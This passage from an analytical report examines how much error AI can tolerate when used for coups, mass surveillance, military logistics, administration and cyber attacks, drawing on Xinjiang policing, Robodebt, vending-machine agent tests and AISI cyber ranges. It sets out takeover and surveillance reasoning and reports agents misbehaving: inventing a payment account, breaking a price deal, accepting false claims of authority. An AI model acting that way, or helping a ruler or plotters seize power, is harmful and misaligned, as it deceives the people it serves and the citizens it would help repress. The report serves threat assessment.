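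The finding that audiences rarely notice false claims doesn't apply here either. A survey participant can't easily check a figure about hospital waiting times in the middle of a chat, but an officer who hears that his commander supports the coup can phone the commander to ask. If a statement makes five such claims and each has a 95% chance of surviving a check, all five survive only 77% of the time. The many factual claims that make AI persuasive in conversation would therefore be a weakness here.

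The evidence on announcements comes from a handful of coups, not experiments, and it doesn't show that bad wording alone has made a coup fail. Problems outside the text, such as Erdoğan's video call or Yanayev's shaking hands, hurt the plotters' announcements in Turkey, the Soviet Union and Benin, and better writing wouldn't have fixed them.

AI could safely draft the plotters' statement even if it makes mistakes. A statement is about a page long, so the plotters can pick the best of several drafts and check it line by line. Errors in the drafts do no harm, provided that nobody outside the plot sees them. It is harder to judge, at the moment of release, whether each claim is still true and whether anyone is free to deny it. AI that decided this on its own, or that kept issuing new statements through the night, would have to be right the first time, despite poor information and people trying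 to deceive it.

### Ratings

| Task | Length of one unit | Cost of one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Routine propaganda | Minutes to hours | Absorbed |
| Announcement that a coup has succeeded | Minutes to hours | Able to end the attempt |

The rating for routine propaganda assumes an operator whom exposure can't seriously hurt, such as a ruler in office or a foreign state. For plotters who still have to hide, a post that can be traced to them falls into one of the two worse categories, depending on who traces it. Correlated failure changes the rating less. If every copy of a model starts refusing, or adds the same stray note to a thousand articles, a ruler may lose a few days of output while his staff find another model, but he can usually spare those days during an entrenchment that lasts years.

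## How many errors can mass surveillance tolerate?

A government that watches its whole population has to judge things like whether a face matches a photograph or whether a message is worth a second look. Most of these judgements take only seconds, but there are far more of them than its officers have time for. Software makes the work manageable through triage. It scores every person or message, and officers look only at those with the highest scores.

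Suppose 10 million people each send 50 messages a day. If each censor can judge 240 messages a day, reading everything would take about two million censors. If software filters the messages first and passes on one in a thousand, about 2,000 censors are enough. The software will discard some important messages and pass on many unimportant ones. How much these errors harm the ruler depends mainly on how rare his targets are and on what his officers do to the people the software flags.

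### Why most alarms are false when targets are rare

Suppose that 1,000 of the 10 million people organise opposition to the ruler. A surveillance system finds 99% of these organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 990 organisers and 99,990 of the 9,999,000 other people. Only about 1% of the roughly 101,000 people flagged are organisers.

In general, if a share b of the population are targets, and the system finds a share s of them and wrongly flags a share f of everyone else, then the share of flagged people who really are targets is

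sb / (sb + f(1 − b)).

When b is one in 10,000, false alarms swamp the correct flags unless f is tiny.

A court that convicted everyone the system flagged would convict 101 innocent people for every organiser. For 90% of the flags to be right, the system could wrongly flag only 110 people, or about one in 91,000. A second check with the same error rates would leave about 980 organisers and 1,000 others, which is much better but still not enough to justify a conviction. Even that improvement depends on the second check's errors being independent of the first's, so an officer who reads the same phone records and trusts the score adds very little.

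A list that is 99% wrong can still be useful to a ruler. One in 102 people on the list is an organiser, compared with one in 10,000 citizens, so his officers find organisers about 98 times as often as they would by picking people at random. If he has few officers, he can also make the system stricter so that it flags fewer people. The table compares the original setting with two stricter ones, using invented error rates.

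| Share of organisers found | Share of others wrongly flagged | Organisers flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 990 | 99,990 | 1% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 500 | 1,000 | 33% |

If 5,000 officers can each check one person a day, they need about 20 days to check the first list and less than a day to check the last. A ruler with plenty of officers can check everyone on the first list. A ruler who wants to frighten the whole population may prefer it, because people who can't tell what gets their neighbours arrested will avoid anything that might get them arrested too.

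### The policing platform in Xinjiang

The best-documented case is in Xinjiang, in north-west China, where the authorities have detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims since late 2016. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from sources such as checkpoints, cameras and home visits. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes how the platform works, drawing on a copy of the app that officers use to communicate with it, which a security company reverse-engineered.

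The platform flags people who break its rules, for example by using a phone registered to someone else, using more electricity than normal, or leaving their home area without permission. It then sends an officer an "investigative mission" to question the person or their relatives, fill in a form and record whether they seem suspicious. The app treats 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, and officials also watch for people who often avoid using their front door.

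Much of this seemed to run on simple "if a, then b" rules. For example, if the driver of a car isn't its registered owner, the platform prompts an officer to investigate the driver. Human Rights Watch couldn't log in or examine the central system, so it doesn't know how much further analysis happens there. But the rules it found didn't need AI that could reason or hold a conversation, and they could still help the authorities detain people on a huge scale.

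In one week in June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in four parts of southern Xinjiang, according to a leaked bulletin translated in Inkyfada's *China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 14* (2019). After checking them, officials detained 706 as criminal suspects and sent 15,683 to "education and training", the official term for the camps. They put another 2,096 under preventive surveillance, according to The Irish Times' *China Cables*. So officials confined about two-thirds of the people flagged, but treated only 3% as criminal suspects. The Chinese government called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news", according to ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists.

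A second leak shows why the platform flagged some people. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analyses a list of more than 2,000 detainees from the prefecture of Aksu. The platform had flagged one woman for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number, which belonged to her sister. Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about a tenth of the detentions, but didn't accuse any of those people of committing or planning violence. Officials detained others for being young and "generally untrustworthy".

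The platform's error rate is hard to state because it depends on whom the authorities were looking for. Almost every flag on the Aksu list seems to have been wrong if they wanted people who were planning attacks, but most were right if they wanted anyone with foreign relatives or strong religious habits. Officers had official written instructions to take everyone who "ought to be taken". They also had little reason to look for their own mistakes if, as an official told Human Rights Watch, each area had a quota for arrests.

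The platform also made errors by anyone's definition. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, says that glitches caused early versions to misidentify some people and wrongly mark others as high risk. Police had orders to follow the platform without question.

Operators have reportedly tolerated errors even when a flag could lead to someone's death. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that the army had approved the system's use after a sample check suggested that about 90% of its identifications were correct, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists. It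 described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

If the officers' account is right, the army accepted a list in which one flag in ten was wrong. That list was much more accurate than the one in the false-alarm calculation, where 99 flags in 100 are wrong, but each error had far worse consequences. The account comes from a war, so it is only weak evidence of what a government would accept when policing its own citizens.

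### Does surveillance reduce protest?

Xinjiang shows that a state can run an inaccurate system for years, but not that the system does what the state wants. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial recognition reduces unrest in China. They combined almost three million government purchasing contracts with records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news media reported between 2014 and 2020.

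The researchers couldn't just compare places that had more facial recognition with places that had less, because police bought more of it in the three months after an outbreak of unrest. So they used the weather. Some combinations of conditions, such as rain and thunder, help predict whether unrest will break out in a place when it is also happening elsewhere in China. If facial recognition works, weather that favours unrest should lead to less unrest where the police already have a lot of the technology.

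Favourable weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest where police purchases of facial recognition were higher by one standard deviation (a measure of how much places typically differ). The effect fell by about half where police had also bought more cameras. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals. If the result merely reflected richer or better-run local governments, AI purchases by those other bodies should have shown a similar effect.

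The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half in the simplest version of the analysis. The study also didn't assign the technology to police forces at random, so the forces that bought more may have differed in ways that the data don't capture.

Beraja and colleagues didn't measure how often the software identified the wrong person. But if their result is right, facial recognition in the 2010s didn't make enough errors to cancel its effect. It may have worked partly by deterrence, which requires people to believe that the police can recognise them, whether or not the police usually can.

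Police forces also hired fewer people in the year after they bought the technology, and a larger share of the new hires were desk officers rather than patrol officers. One would expect this from triage, because software can monitor the streets but people still have to review the alarms.

### What language models add

Older systems compare faces and match keywords, whereas language models can summarise what someone wrote and combine it with other records. Chinese police have begun to use them. In February 2025, Hangzhou announced that it had added a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to its "City Brain", which brings together data from across the city. Ryan and colleagues found similar announcements from many local police forces, which listed uses such as assessing risks and deciding where to send officers. A county force in Gansu province wrote that its system could analyse suspects'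 movements and the features of vehicles.

These announcements are poor evidence of what the systems can do. Ryan and colleagues point out that the agencies and the companies that sell to them have reasons to exaggerate, and that some of the capabilities may be only marketing. They think police are still in the early stages of using generative AI, and that it is probably most useful for handling large amounts of data and helping officials act quickly.

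China's courts are a weak check on these errors. They acquitted only 418 people in 2024. In Shanghai, prosecutors use software that can review evidence and recommend a sentence. If the software recommends prison and the prosecutor prefers probation, he has to explain why and fill in an approval form, so agreeing with the software is less work. The defence can't see the data or the algorithm behind the recommendation, so it has little chance of finding a mistake.

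Censorship is further along, and Ryan and colleagues report that AI now does much of this work in China. Baidu, the search engine company, sells a system that estimates how likely a post is to break the rules. Depending on the score, it can block the post, slow its spread or queue it for human review. Human reviewers deal with satire, coded language and changes in what the party considers sensitive. In more than 100 job advertisements for censors, companies still sought people for this work, including some who speak other languages. DeepSeek's models and most other commercial ones aren't good enough at languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan, so the state is paying for models that are.

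Mistakes in censorship usually do the censor little harm. If the software deletes a harmless recipe, the person who posted it is annoyed. If it misses a joke about the president, some people see the joke before a reviewer removes it. A Chinese national standard from 2025 even sets a tolerable error rate for the data that companies use to train chatbots. A company has to check at least 4,000 items by hand, and up to 4% of them can contain material that the state wants kept out.

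This kind of surveillance also requires little obedience from the AI. A program that compares faces can't refuse, and if a company's language model refuses to sort messages, the police can switch to a model they run themselves, as propagandists do.

### What false alarms cost the ruler

So far the errors have mostly harmed the people flagged. They can also harm the ruler, for example when he creates opponents by arresting the wrong people.

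Suppose he detains everyone on the list of 101,000. He removes 990 organisers, but if one in 100 of the other 99,990 people leaves detention determined to organise against him, about 1,000 new organisers replace them. The result is the same if each person wrongly detained has four close relatives and one in 400 of those relatives becomes an organiser. No source used here measures how often detention turns people into organisers. The share of relatives could be much higher than one in 400, but fear may also keep most new opponents quiet for years.

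A ruler can reduce the harm these mistakes do him by treating the people his system flags less harshly. After protests against Covid-19 lockdowns in 2022, Chinese police traced participants who had covered their faces and never dealt with an officer. Ryan and colleagues write that the authorities visited them at home and warned them not to do it again. Warning the wrong person wastes an officer's time and frightens a household, but it makes fewer enemies than detaining that person in a camp for a year. The authorities can also use the data without confronting anyone, for example when they decide who gets a job.

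False alarms also use up officers' time. Xinjiang had sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch residents, and they still struggled to keep up. An official who worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that nobody could finish all the checks if they did them seriously. When the system lost track of a villager, officials would go to his house and ask whether he had been working in the fields and not gone anywhere. If he said yes, they recorded that everything was fine. They rarely marked anyone as suspicious any more, which the official thought was due to either conscience or tiredness.

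This kind of overload can undo the advantage of triage. If officers have time to check only one flagged person in ten properly and dismiss the rest, they will find about 99 of the 990 organisers the system flags. The ruler might do better with the strictest setting in the table, which flags only 500 organisers but produces a list short enough for officers to check properly.

The officials' shortcuts also protected some innocent people. The platform applied its rules, but some officials quietly stopped acting on them. The app scored officials on how well they did their tasks, presumably to discourage this. If AI could also do the checks, the ruler would get more thorough investigations, and villagers would lose whatever protection tired or reluctant officials gave them.

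### Finding a plot inside the elite

The system misses 1% of the organisers, which is only ten people. They probably wouldn't make much difference to a protest movement that has lost the other 990, but ten soldiers were enough to take power in Ghana in 1981. So for a ruler who fears a coup, missing one plot can matter more than thousands of correct flags.

False alarms seem to be less of a problem when looking for coup plotters, because there are fewer people to watch. Suppose 5,000 officers and officials are senior enough to join a coup, and 20 of them are plotting one. A system with the same error rates as before would flag about 20 plotters and 50 others, so 28% of its flags would be right instead of 1%.

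But those error rates would be very hard to achieve. A facial recognition company can test its software on millions of photographs, whereas Powell and Thyne's dataset contains fewer than 500 coup attempts worldwide since 1950, and most of those plotters left no phone records. Plotters also look like people doing their jobs, because generals routinely meet other generals, make private calls and discuss where troops are. To tell a plot from a normal week, an investigator has to know who dislikes whom and notice when that changes, which can take months.

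The system might need to find only one of the 20 plotters, since one arrest could expose the rest. If it had a 50% chance of catching each plotter, and its misses were independent, the chance of missing all 20 would be less than one in a million. But plotters learn from each other, and if they all leave their phones at home and talk in gardens, the system may miss all of them for the same reason. The chance of missing all 20 could then be close to 50%.

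The plotters may also run the surveillance. In Moscow in 1991, a better system for watching officials would have reported to the head of the KGB, who was one of the plotters. Software may help check a tip like the one that exposed Turkey's plotters, but it can't easily replace the officer who gave it.

False alarms also do more harm here. A ruler who wrongly questions 50 shopkeepers can usually forget about them. If he wrongly questions 50 senior officers, he shows them that they may be purged next, which gives them a reason to join a plot they had known nothing about. He also needs those officers to defend him if a coup starts.

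Plotters have a similar problem when they decide which colleagues to approach. If software wrongly classifies a colonel as sympathetic, a single conversation with him may get them arrested.

### Ratings

| Task | Length of one unit | Cost of one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Watching a population: one message, post or face | Minutes to hours | Absorbed |
| Watching a population: one file on a flagged person | Minutes to hours, sometimes days | Absorbed |
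| Finding a conspiracy inside the elite: one investigation | Days to weeks, sometimes months | Able to end the attempt |

The ratings for watching a population cover single errors, and they assume that the ruler is already in office and has enough officers to deal with the alarms. If a faulty update made the system flag 10% of the population instead of 1%, the list would grow from about 101,000 people to a million, and his officers would have to ignore most of it until someone fixed the software. He could probably recover from this unless a large protest began before the fix.

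The rating for conspiracies applies to plots that investigators miss. If they mistakenly accuse a loyal general, the ruler may be able to repair the damage with an apology and a promotion, provided the general believes the apology is sincere.

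## Can AI run the logistics and paperwork of a takeover?

Once a ruler has a list of opponents, someone still has to move soldiers to their doors and process their dismissals. Moving the soldiers is logistics, which means getting people and supplies to the right place on time. Processing the dismissals is part of administration, which here covers the drafting, screening and case decisions a government uses to tighten its control, such as writing a decree, vetting a judge or stopping a critic's pension.

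Logistics and paperwork both consist largely of short tasks. A mistake in logistics delays or misdirects whatever comes next, but a wrong decision about one pension usually harms only the pensioner. It affects the ruler only if someone with power over him objects.

### How delays spread

Suppose a battalion has to reach the capital by dawn, and the fuel tanker arrives at its barracks two hours late. The lorries then leave late, and so does everyone waiting for them. But a late step isn't a failed one, as it would be in a chain where every step has to work. If the schedule contains spare time, the delay shrinks as it passes along:

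delay after a step = delay before it + any new delay − spare time,

or zero if that comes out negative. With 30 minutes to spare at each of the next four steps, the two-hour delay falls to 90 minutes, then 60, then 30, then nothing. With no spare time, the battalion arrives two hours late, and every new delay adds to that.

Stocks also absorb mistakes. A barracks that burns 1,000 litres of fuel a day and keeps 5,000 in its tanks can go five days without a delivery. People correct many of the other mistakes. A sergeant who receives the wrong ammunition phones the depot, and a driver who runs low on fuel stops at a petrol station. All this would help a mediocre AI planner, as long as people still carried out its plans.

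Coup plotters lack most of these cushions. They can't build up large stocks without raising suspicion, and they may have to change the timetable at short notice, as Turkey's plotters did when they started hours early. Soldiers who dislike their orders may not try to fix a delay. So a delay that would hardly matter during entrenchment could defeat a coup, as the late helicopters in Seoul suggest.

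### What armed forces use AI for

The US military's Maven Smart System, which Palantir develops, combines satellite images, intelligence reports, maps and other data in one interface. More than 100,000 people use it, according to an official cited in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) describes how the system began as a tool for intelligence and operations and is spreading to logistics, supply chains and budgets. Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps has replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application.

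The most detailed account of AI's use in logistics comes from Transportation Command, or Transcom, which moves American troops and cargo around the world. When the war with Iran began in February 2026, data specialists sitting beside Transcom's operators built about 33 tools in two weeks. In Vincent's *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (2026), Transcom's chief data and AI officer describes two of them. One picked out the diplomatic cables that mattered for transport, such as those about restrictions on flying over a country. The other took about 15 seconds to summarise what had moved in the past day and how much of it was late, a task that used to occupy four or five people for hours.

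Both tools do short tasks whose output a person can check. The specialists had to deliver a first version of each app within 24 hours, so a bad one wasted little work. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* reports that about half of the apps are still in use, but it found no independent confirmation of the official's figures.

Independent evidence is scarce in general. The Pentagon inspector general's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* is classified, and the public record shows only that one recommendation remains open. Most of the officials who praise Maven work on it or depend on it.

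MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* reports that the Defense Logistics Agency, which handles roughly 13 billion transactions, was still trying in October 2026 to fix inconsistent practices that make its information hard to share and use. A better model wouldn't help if a depot's records were wrong. Lawrence's *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (2026) quotes a warning from Transcom's commander that enemies could manipulate algorithms and lead logisticians into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence". Plotters would face the same risk from within their own army, because officers loyal to the government could enter false reports.

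AI that helps write whole military plans seems to be at an earlier stage. Thunderforge, a project for which the Pentagon hired Scale AI in March 2025, is meant to help with planning and decisions and to simulate wargames (DefenseScoop, 2025). Its agents point out weaknesses in plans that people have written. Commanders in the Pacific tried parts of it in a tabletop exercise that June, when it was still in its early stages (relayed in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*). Later programmes also seem to be mostly in trials. The Air Force used WarMatrix in a two-week wargame in March 2026 (U.S. Air Force, *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability*), and the Army still called its planning tool, COA-GPT, experimental in July 2026 (U.S. Army, *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*).

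### Agents that run shops

None of these programmes shows what happens when AI manages supplies for months by itself. Tests in which agents run small businesses come closer. In the most relevant, Shi, Li and colleagues' *AutoVend* (2026), one agent manages 20 simulated vending machines and a shared warehouse for 180 days. Orders take three days to arrive, and each visit to a machine costs money.

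Shi and colleagues compared five models with a simple program that forecasts demand from recent sales and reorders by formula. Each started with 40,000 yuan. The program finished with about 211,000. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, averaged 309,000, but the other four averaged between 92,000 and 148,000. A quartermaster would therefore have done better with the formula, parts of which date from the 1950s, than with most of the models. Still, all 15 of the models' runs made a profit, so none of their mistakes ruined the business.

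The agents made the kinds of mistakes that army depots also see. One ordered 80 more units of a product that wasn't selling when the warehouse already held 2,158. Another sent someone to the same machine two days in a row, the second time to add only four items. A third tried to hand out stock it didn't have, corrected the error, and repeated it five days later. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left machines empty about a quarter of the time, even though the warehouse had products for them.

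Older agents sometimes failed more dramatically. In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), which simulates a single vending machine, every model had runs that broke down. One agent wrongly treated its orders as delivered, couldn't restock, declared the business closed, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee kept coming out of its account. The breakdowns didn't clearly coincide with when the agent's memory filled up.

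A later version of the test lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and failed deliveries. Its makers estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that when three recent models ran competing machines in August 2026, Claude Opus 5 came first with an average of $11,182. Competition probably lowered all three models' earnings. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it.

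In 2025, Anthropic had a Claude model run a small shop for real customers in its San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the model told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and announced the end of its discount codes but brought them back within days.

In the second phase, newer models and better tools nearly eliminated the weeks in which the business lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) attributes much of the improvement to a rule that the agent must check prices and delivery times before answering. A second agent acting as its manager helped much less. The manager approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused, and Anthropic thinks it shared many of the first agent's blind spots because both were the same model. A ruler who used one copy of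 a model to check another's work might have the same problem.

The agents were also easily confused about who was in charge. After employees made unsupported claims about a vote on the manager's name, the shopkeeper agent announced that a member of staff had become the real chief executive, and people had to step in. During a coup, two colonels may both claim to command the same depot, and an agent that accepted the most recent claim would be unreliable for both.

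Newer agents still lose money in real shops. In April 2026, an agent called Luna took over a shop in San Francisco with a budget of $100,000 and two human employees, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Five months later it had a little over $60,000 left. It was charging $48 for a $25 book, and its owners had stepped in several times because it didn't reliably follow labour law, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). A café in Stockholm with an AI manager makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days the AI alone costs as much as the café takes in, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026).

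A government can tolerate this kind of failure better than a shop can, because it doesn't have to make a profit from its depots. A ruler may accept wasting a tenth of his fuel if it means he no longer has to trust the officers who used to manage it.

### Programmes that ran for years with high error rates

The best evidence on administration comes from governments that automated decisions about their citizens and got a great many wrong. None of these programmes was part of a seizure of power, so they are evidence only of how much error an administration can absorb.

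The Michigan figures in the table come from the state agency's own review, the Australian figures from the court that approved a settlement in 2021, and the Dutch figure from the compensation scheme.

| Programme | How long it ran | Known errors | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS, Michigan | About two years, from October 2013 | About 70% of 62,784 findings of fraud | A federal lawsuit and outside scrutiny |
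| Robodebt, Australia | About four years, until November 2019 | More than A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts, claimed from about 433,000 people | A test case in the Federal Court |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | More than ten years, until 2019 | No overall rate, but roughly 40,000 parents recognised as victims | Journalists, members of parliament and a change in case law |

MiDAS was software that looked for fraud in unemployment claims. It flagged discrepancies between records as suspicious and sent claimants questionnaires, often through online accounts they no longer checked. If claimants didn't reply, it could classify them as having committed fraud. The unemployment agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took it from wages and tax refunds. Of the fraud findings the software made without staff, 85% were wrong, as were 44% of those in which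 staff had some part.

Robodebt estimated people's fortnightly income by averaging their earnings over the year. If someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half, the software spread the A$26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights. It then counted A$1,000 of income in each fortnight on benefits and could demand money that the person had never owed. Some recipients had been overpaid, so the share of wrong amounts is unknown, but debts based only on this averaging were unlawful. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had raised doubts about the scheme's legality before it began.

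The Dutch tax authority made parents repay a full year or more of childcare benefits over small mistakes such as a missing signature. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to choose which claims to check, and Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model gave people without Dutch nationality higher risk scores. Much of the harm came from officials and a harsh reading of the law, so better software alone wouldn't have prevented it.

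### AI reviews in the United States

American agencies have since used language models for similar work. In early 2025, a software engineer on the government's cost-cutting team, DOGE, wrote a program that used AI to decide which Department of Veterans Affairs contracts to cut. ProPublica obtained the code and reported in June 2025 that the AI received only about the first 2,500 words of each contract. It valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth only $35,000 in total. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts for possible cancellation.

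The department defended the review as common sense and said its staff checked contracts before ending them. The engineer told ProPublica that he wouldn't recommend anyone run his code and just follow its output. If staff did check every contract properly, the program's errors mostly wasted their time. Critics doubted that staff had enough time or information to do this.

Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department would use AI to search the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students for signs of support for Hamas. Officials said a visa is a privilege and they had a duty to remove supporters of terrorism. Civil liberties groups replied that software can't reliably tell support for Hamas from lawful protest, and that the searches would frighten students into silence. Neither side has published an error rate.

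In a separate review that spring, immigration officials ran about 1.3 million students' names through a criminal records database, got roughly 6,400 matches, and cancelled thousands of students' immigration records. The government said it was looking for people with criminal histories, but some of those who lost their records had faced only minor charges or had their charges dropped. Students sued across the country, dozens of judges ordered the records restored, and the government reversed course within about a month. The review seems to have needed only ordinary database matching, not a language model.

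AI is also starting to draft official documents. The Pentagon is exploring pilot programmes in which AI writes contracts and helps with legal advice while people stay involved. According to Defense One, the Pentagon's AI chief said that 90% of the language in such contracts is standard. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and that the department's top lawyer had told staff the rules only needed to be good enough.

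### Who makes errors expensive?

In Michigan and Australia, wrong decisions brought the government money until lawyers, journalists and auditors made them costly. If that is typical, administrative errors should harm a ruler less as he weakens those people.

The cases broadly support this. Where courts intervened at once, as with the American students, the programme lasted weeks. In Australia, tribunal members began ruling against averaged debts in 2017, but their decisions weren't published and the department didn't appeal, so the scheme continued until a case reached a court whose ruling the department couldn't ignore. Dutch parents could also go to court, but for years the highest administrative court deferred to the government and upheld the harsh repayments, which left parents with little more protection than if they'd had no court. In Xinjiang, nobody independent could intervene, and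 police relied on a platform with known glitches.

Turkey is a closer comparison because its errors occurred while limits on a ruler were being removed. After the failed coup of 2016, the government dismissed about 125,000 public employees by emergency decree. A special commission took until 2023 to finish reviewing the dismissals and accepted only about one appeal in seven. Prosecutors had treated use of the messaging app ByLock as evidence that someone belonged to the network they blamed for the coup. In December 2017 they admitted that 11,480 phone numbers were on the list of users by mistake. President Erdoğan won re-election in 2018.

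This is a weak test because the countries differ in many other ways. It also includes only programmes that were exposed, and undiscovered ones may have lasted longer.

Exposure hurt politicians less than one might expect. Australia's government won an election in May 2019 while Robodebt was still running. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the benefits scandal in January 2021, but the prime minister's party came first again two months later and he kept his job. Both countries had working courts and newspapers, but the people harmed were too few or too poor to threaten the government.

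Errors that hit a ruler's own supporters can hurt him even if no court steps in. From 2016, a new payroll system in Canada paid public servants too much, too little or nothing, and by the next year more than 150,000 of them were waiting for corrections. They kept working, but soldiers who go unpaid for three months may be less patient, and they could use their weapons against the ruler.

### Ratings

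| Task | Length of one unit | Cost of one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics before a coup or during entrenchment: one movement or supply order | Minutes to hours | Recoverable |
| Logistics during the open attempt: one movement with a fixed deadline | Minutes to hours | Able to end the attempt |
| Administration: one decision about a citizen | Minutes to hours | Absorbed |
| Administration: one decree or law drafted, or one official vetted | Minutes to hours, sometimes days to weeks | Recoverable |

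The first rating assumes that the order doesn't reveal the plot. An unexplained request for ammunition near the capital might reveal it, in which case it would belong in the worst category.

The ratings for administration apply to a ruler who is already in office and has time to correct his mistakes. He can amend a badly drafted law or dismiss a disloyal judge, but dismissing the judge is harder if the judge has already ruled against him and the army obeys the ruling.

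## Do cyber operations survive failed attempts?

Cyber operations, which here means breaking into networks to copy information or to stop the networks from working, are easier to retry than most tasks in a takeover. An intruder who fails to get into a network can often try again the same afternoon or pick a different one, while a ruler who appoints the wrong judge may have to put up with him for months.

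An intruder usually has many possible targets and learns quickly whether an attempt has worked, whereas plotters may wait weeks to find out what a general really thinks. Attempts are also cheap. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that one try at a large simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model that anyone can download.

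Real attackers seem to be taking advantage of this. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the NCSC found that the attackers exploited old weaknesses and could do nothing that ordinary attackers can't, but their attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent.

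An intruder who tried 30 networks, with an independent 10% chance of getting into each, would get into three on average and have a 96% chance of getting into at least one. But any failure can set off an alarm, after which the defenders may fix the weakness and try to find out who was responsible. If one failure in 20 exposed the whole campaign, he would have a 75% chance of being exposed during the 30 attempts. As with propaganda, exposure hurts a foreign operator much less than it hurts a plotter at home, and a spy also keeps whatever he has already copied.

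### How much of an attack AI can complete

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 tries. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model finished it in 6 of 10. That version also finished a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 tries.

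If every step had the same independent chance of succeeding, 3 successes in 10 attempts would mean a chance of about 96.3% per step, and 6 in 10 would mean about 98.4%. A gain of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the success rate of the whole attack.

The first version completed 22 steps on average, so its seven failed attempts averaged about 18. In a real network, an intruder who gives up after 18 steps leaves plenty of evidence for someone to find.

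The simulation had no active defenders and lacked security tools that companies often use. The model started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alerts. The test therefore measures p, the chance that one try succeeds, but not e, the chance that a failed try exposes the intruder. If p were 0.3 and e were 0.5, the intruder would have only a 46% chance of succeeding before being exposed.

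AISI also estimates the best models' 80% time horizon for cyber tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, which is almost threefold growth in a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI doesn't yet know whether they mark a faster one.

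This measure no longer captures the limits of the strongest models. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process. The tasks also test separate skills, such as finding a flaw in one program, so they are weaker evidence about whole attacks than the simulations are.

### A network built to be harder

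On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security controls and no deliberate weaknesses. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network's most protected part in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed, and an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The network took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

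Twelve successes in twelve runs do not rule out a 10% failure rate. A model with that rate would still succeed twelve times in a row 28% of the time. All the runs also used the same network, so they are weak evidence of how often the model would succeed on other networks.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) lists several conditions that favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. The network had automated protection but no security staff, and it lacked the latest updates. A configuration mistake also let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended.

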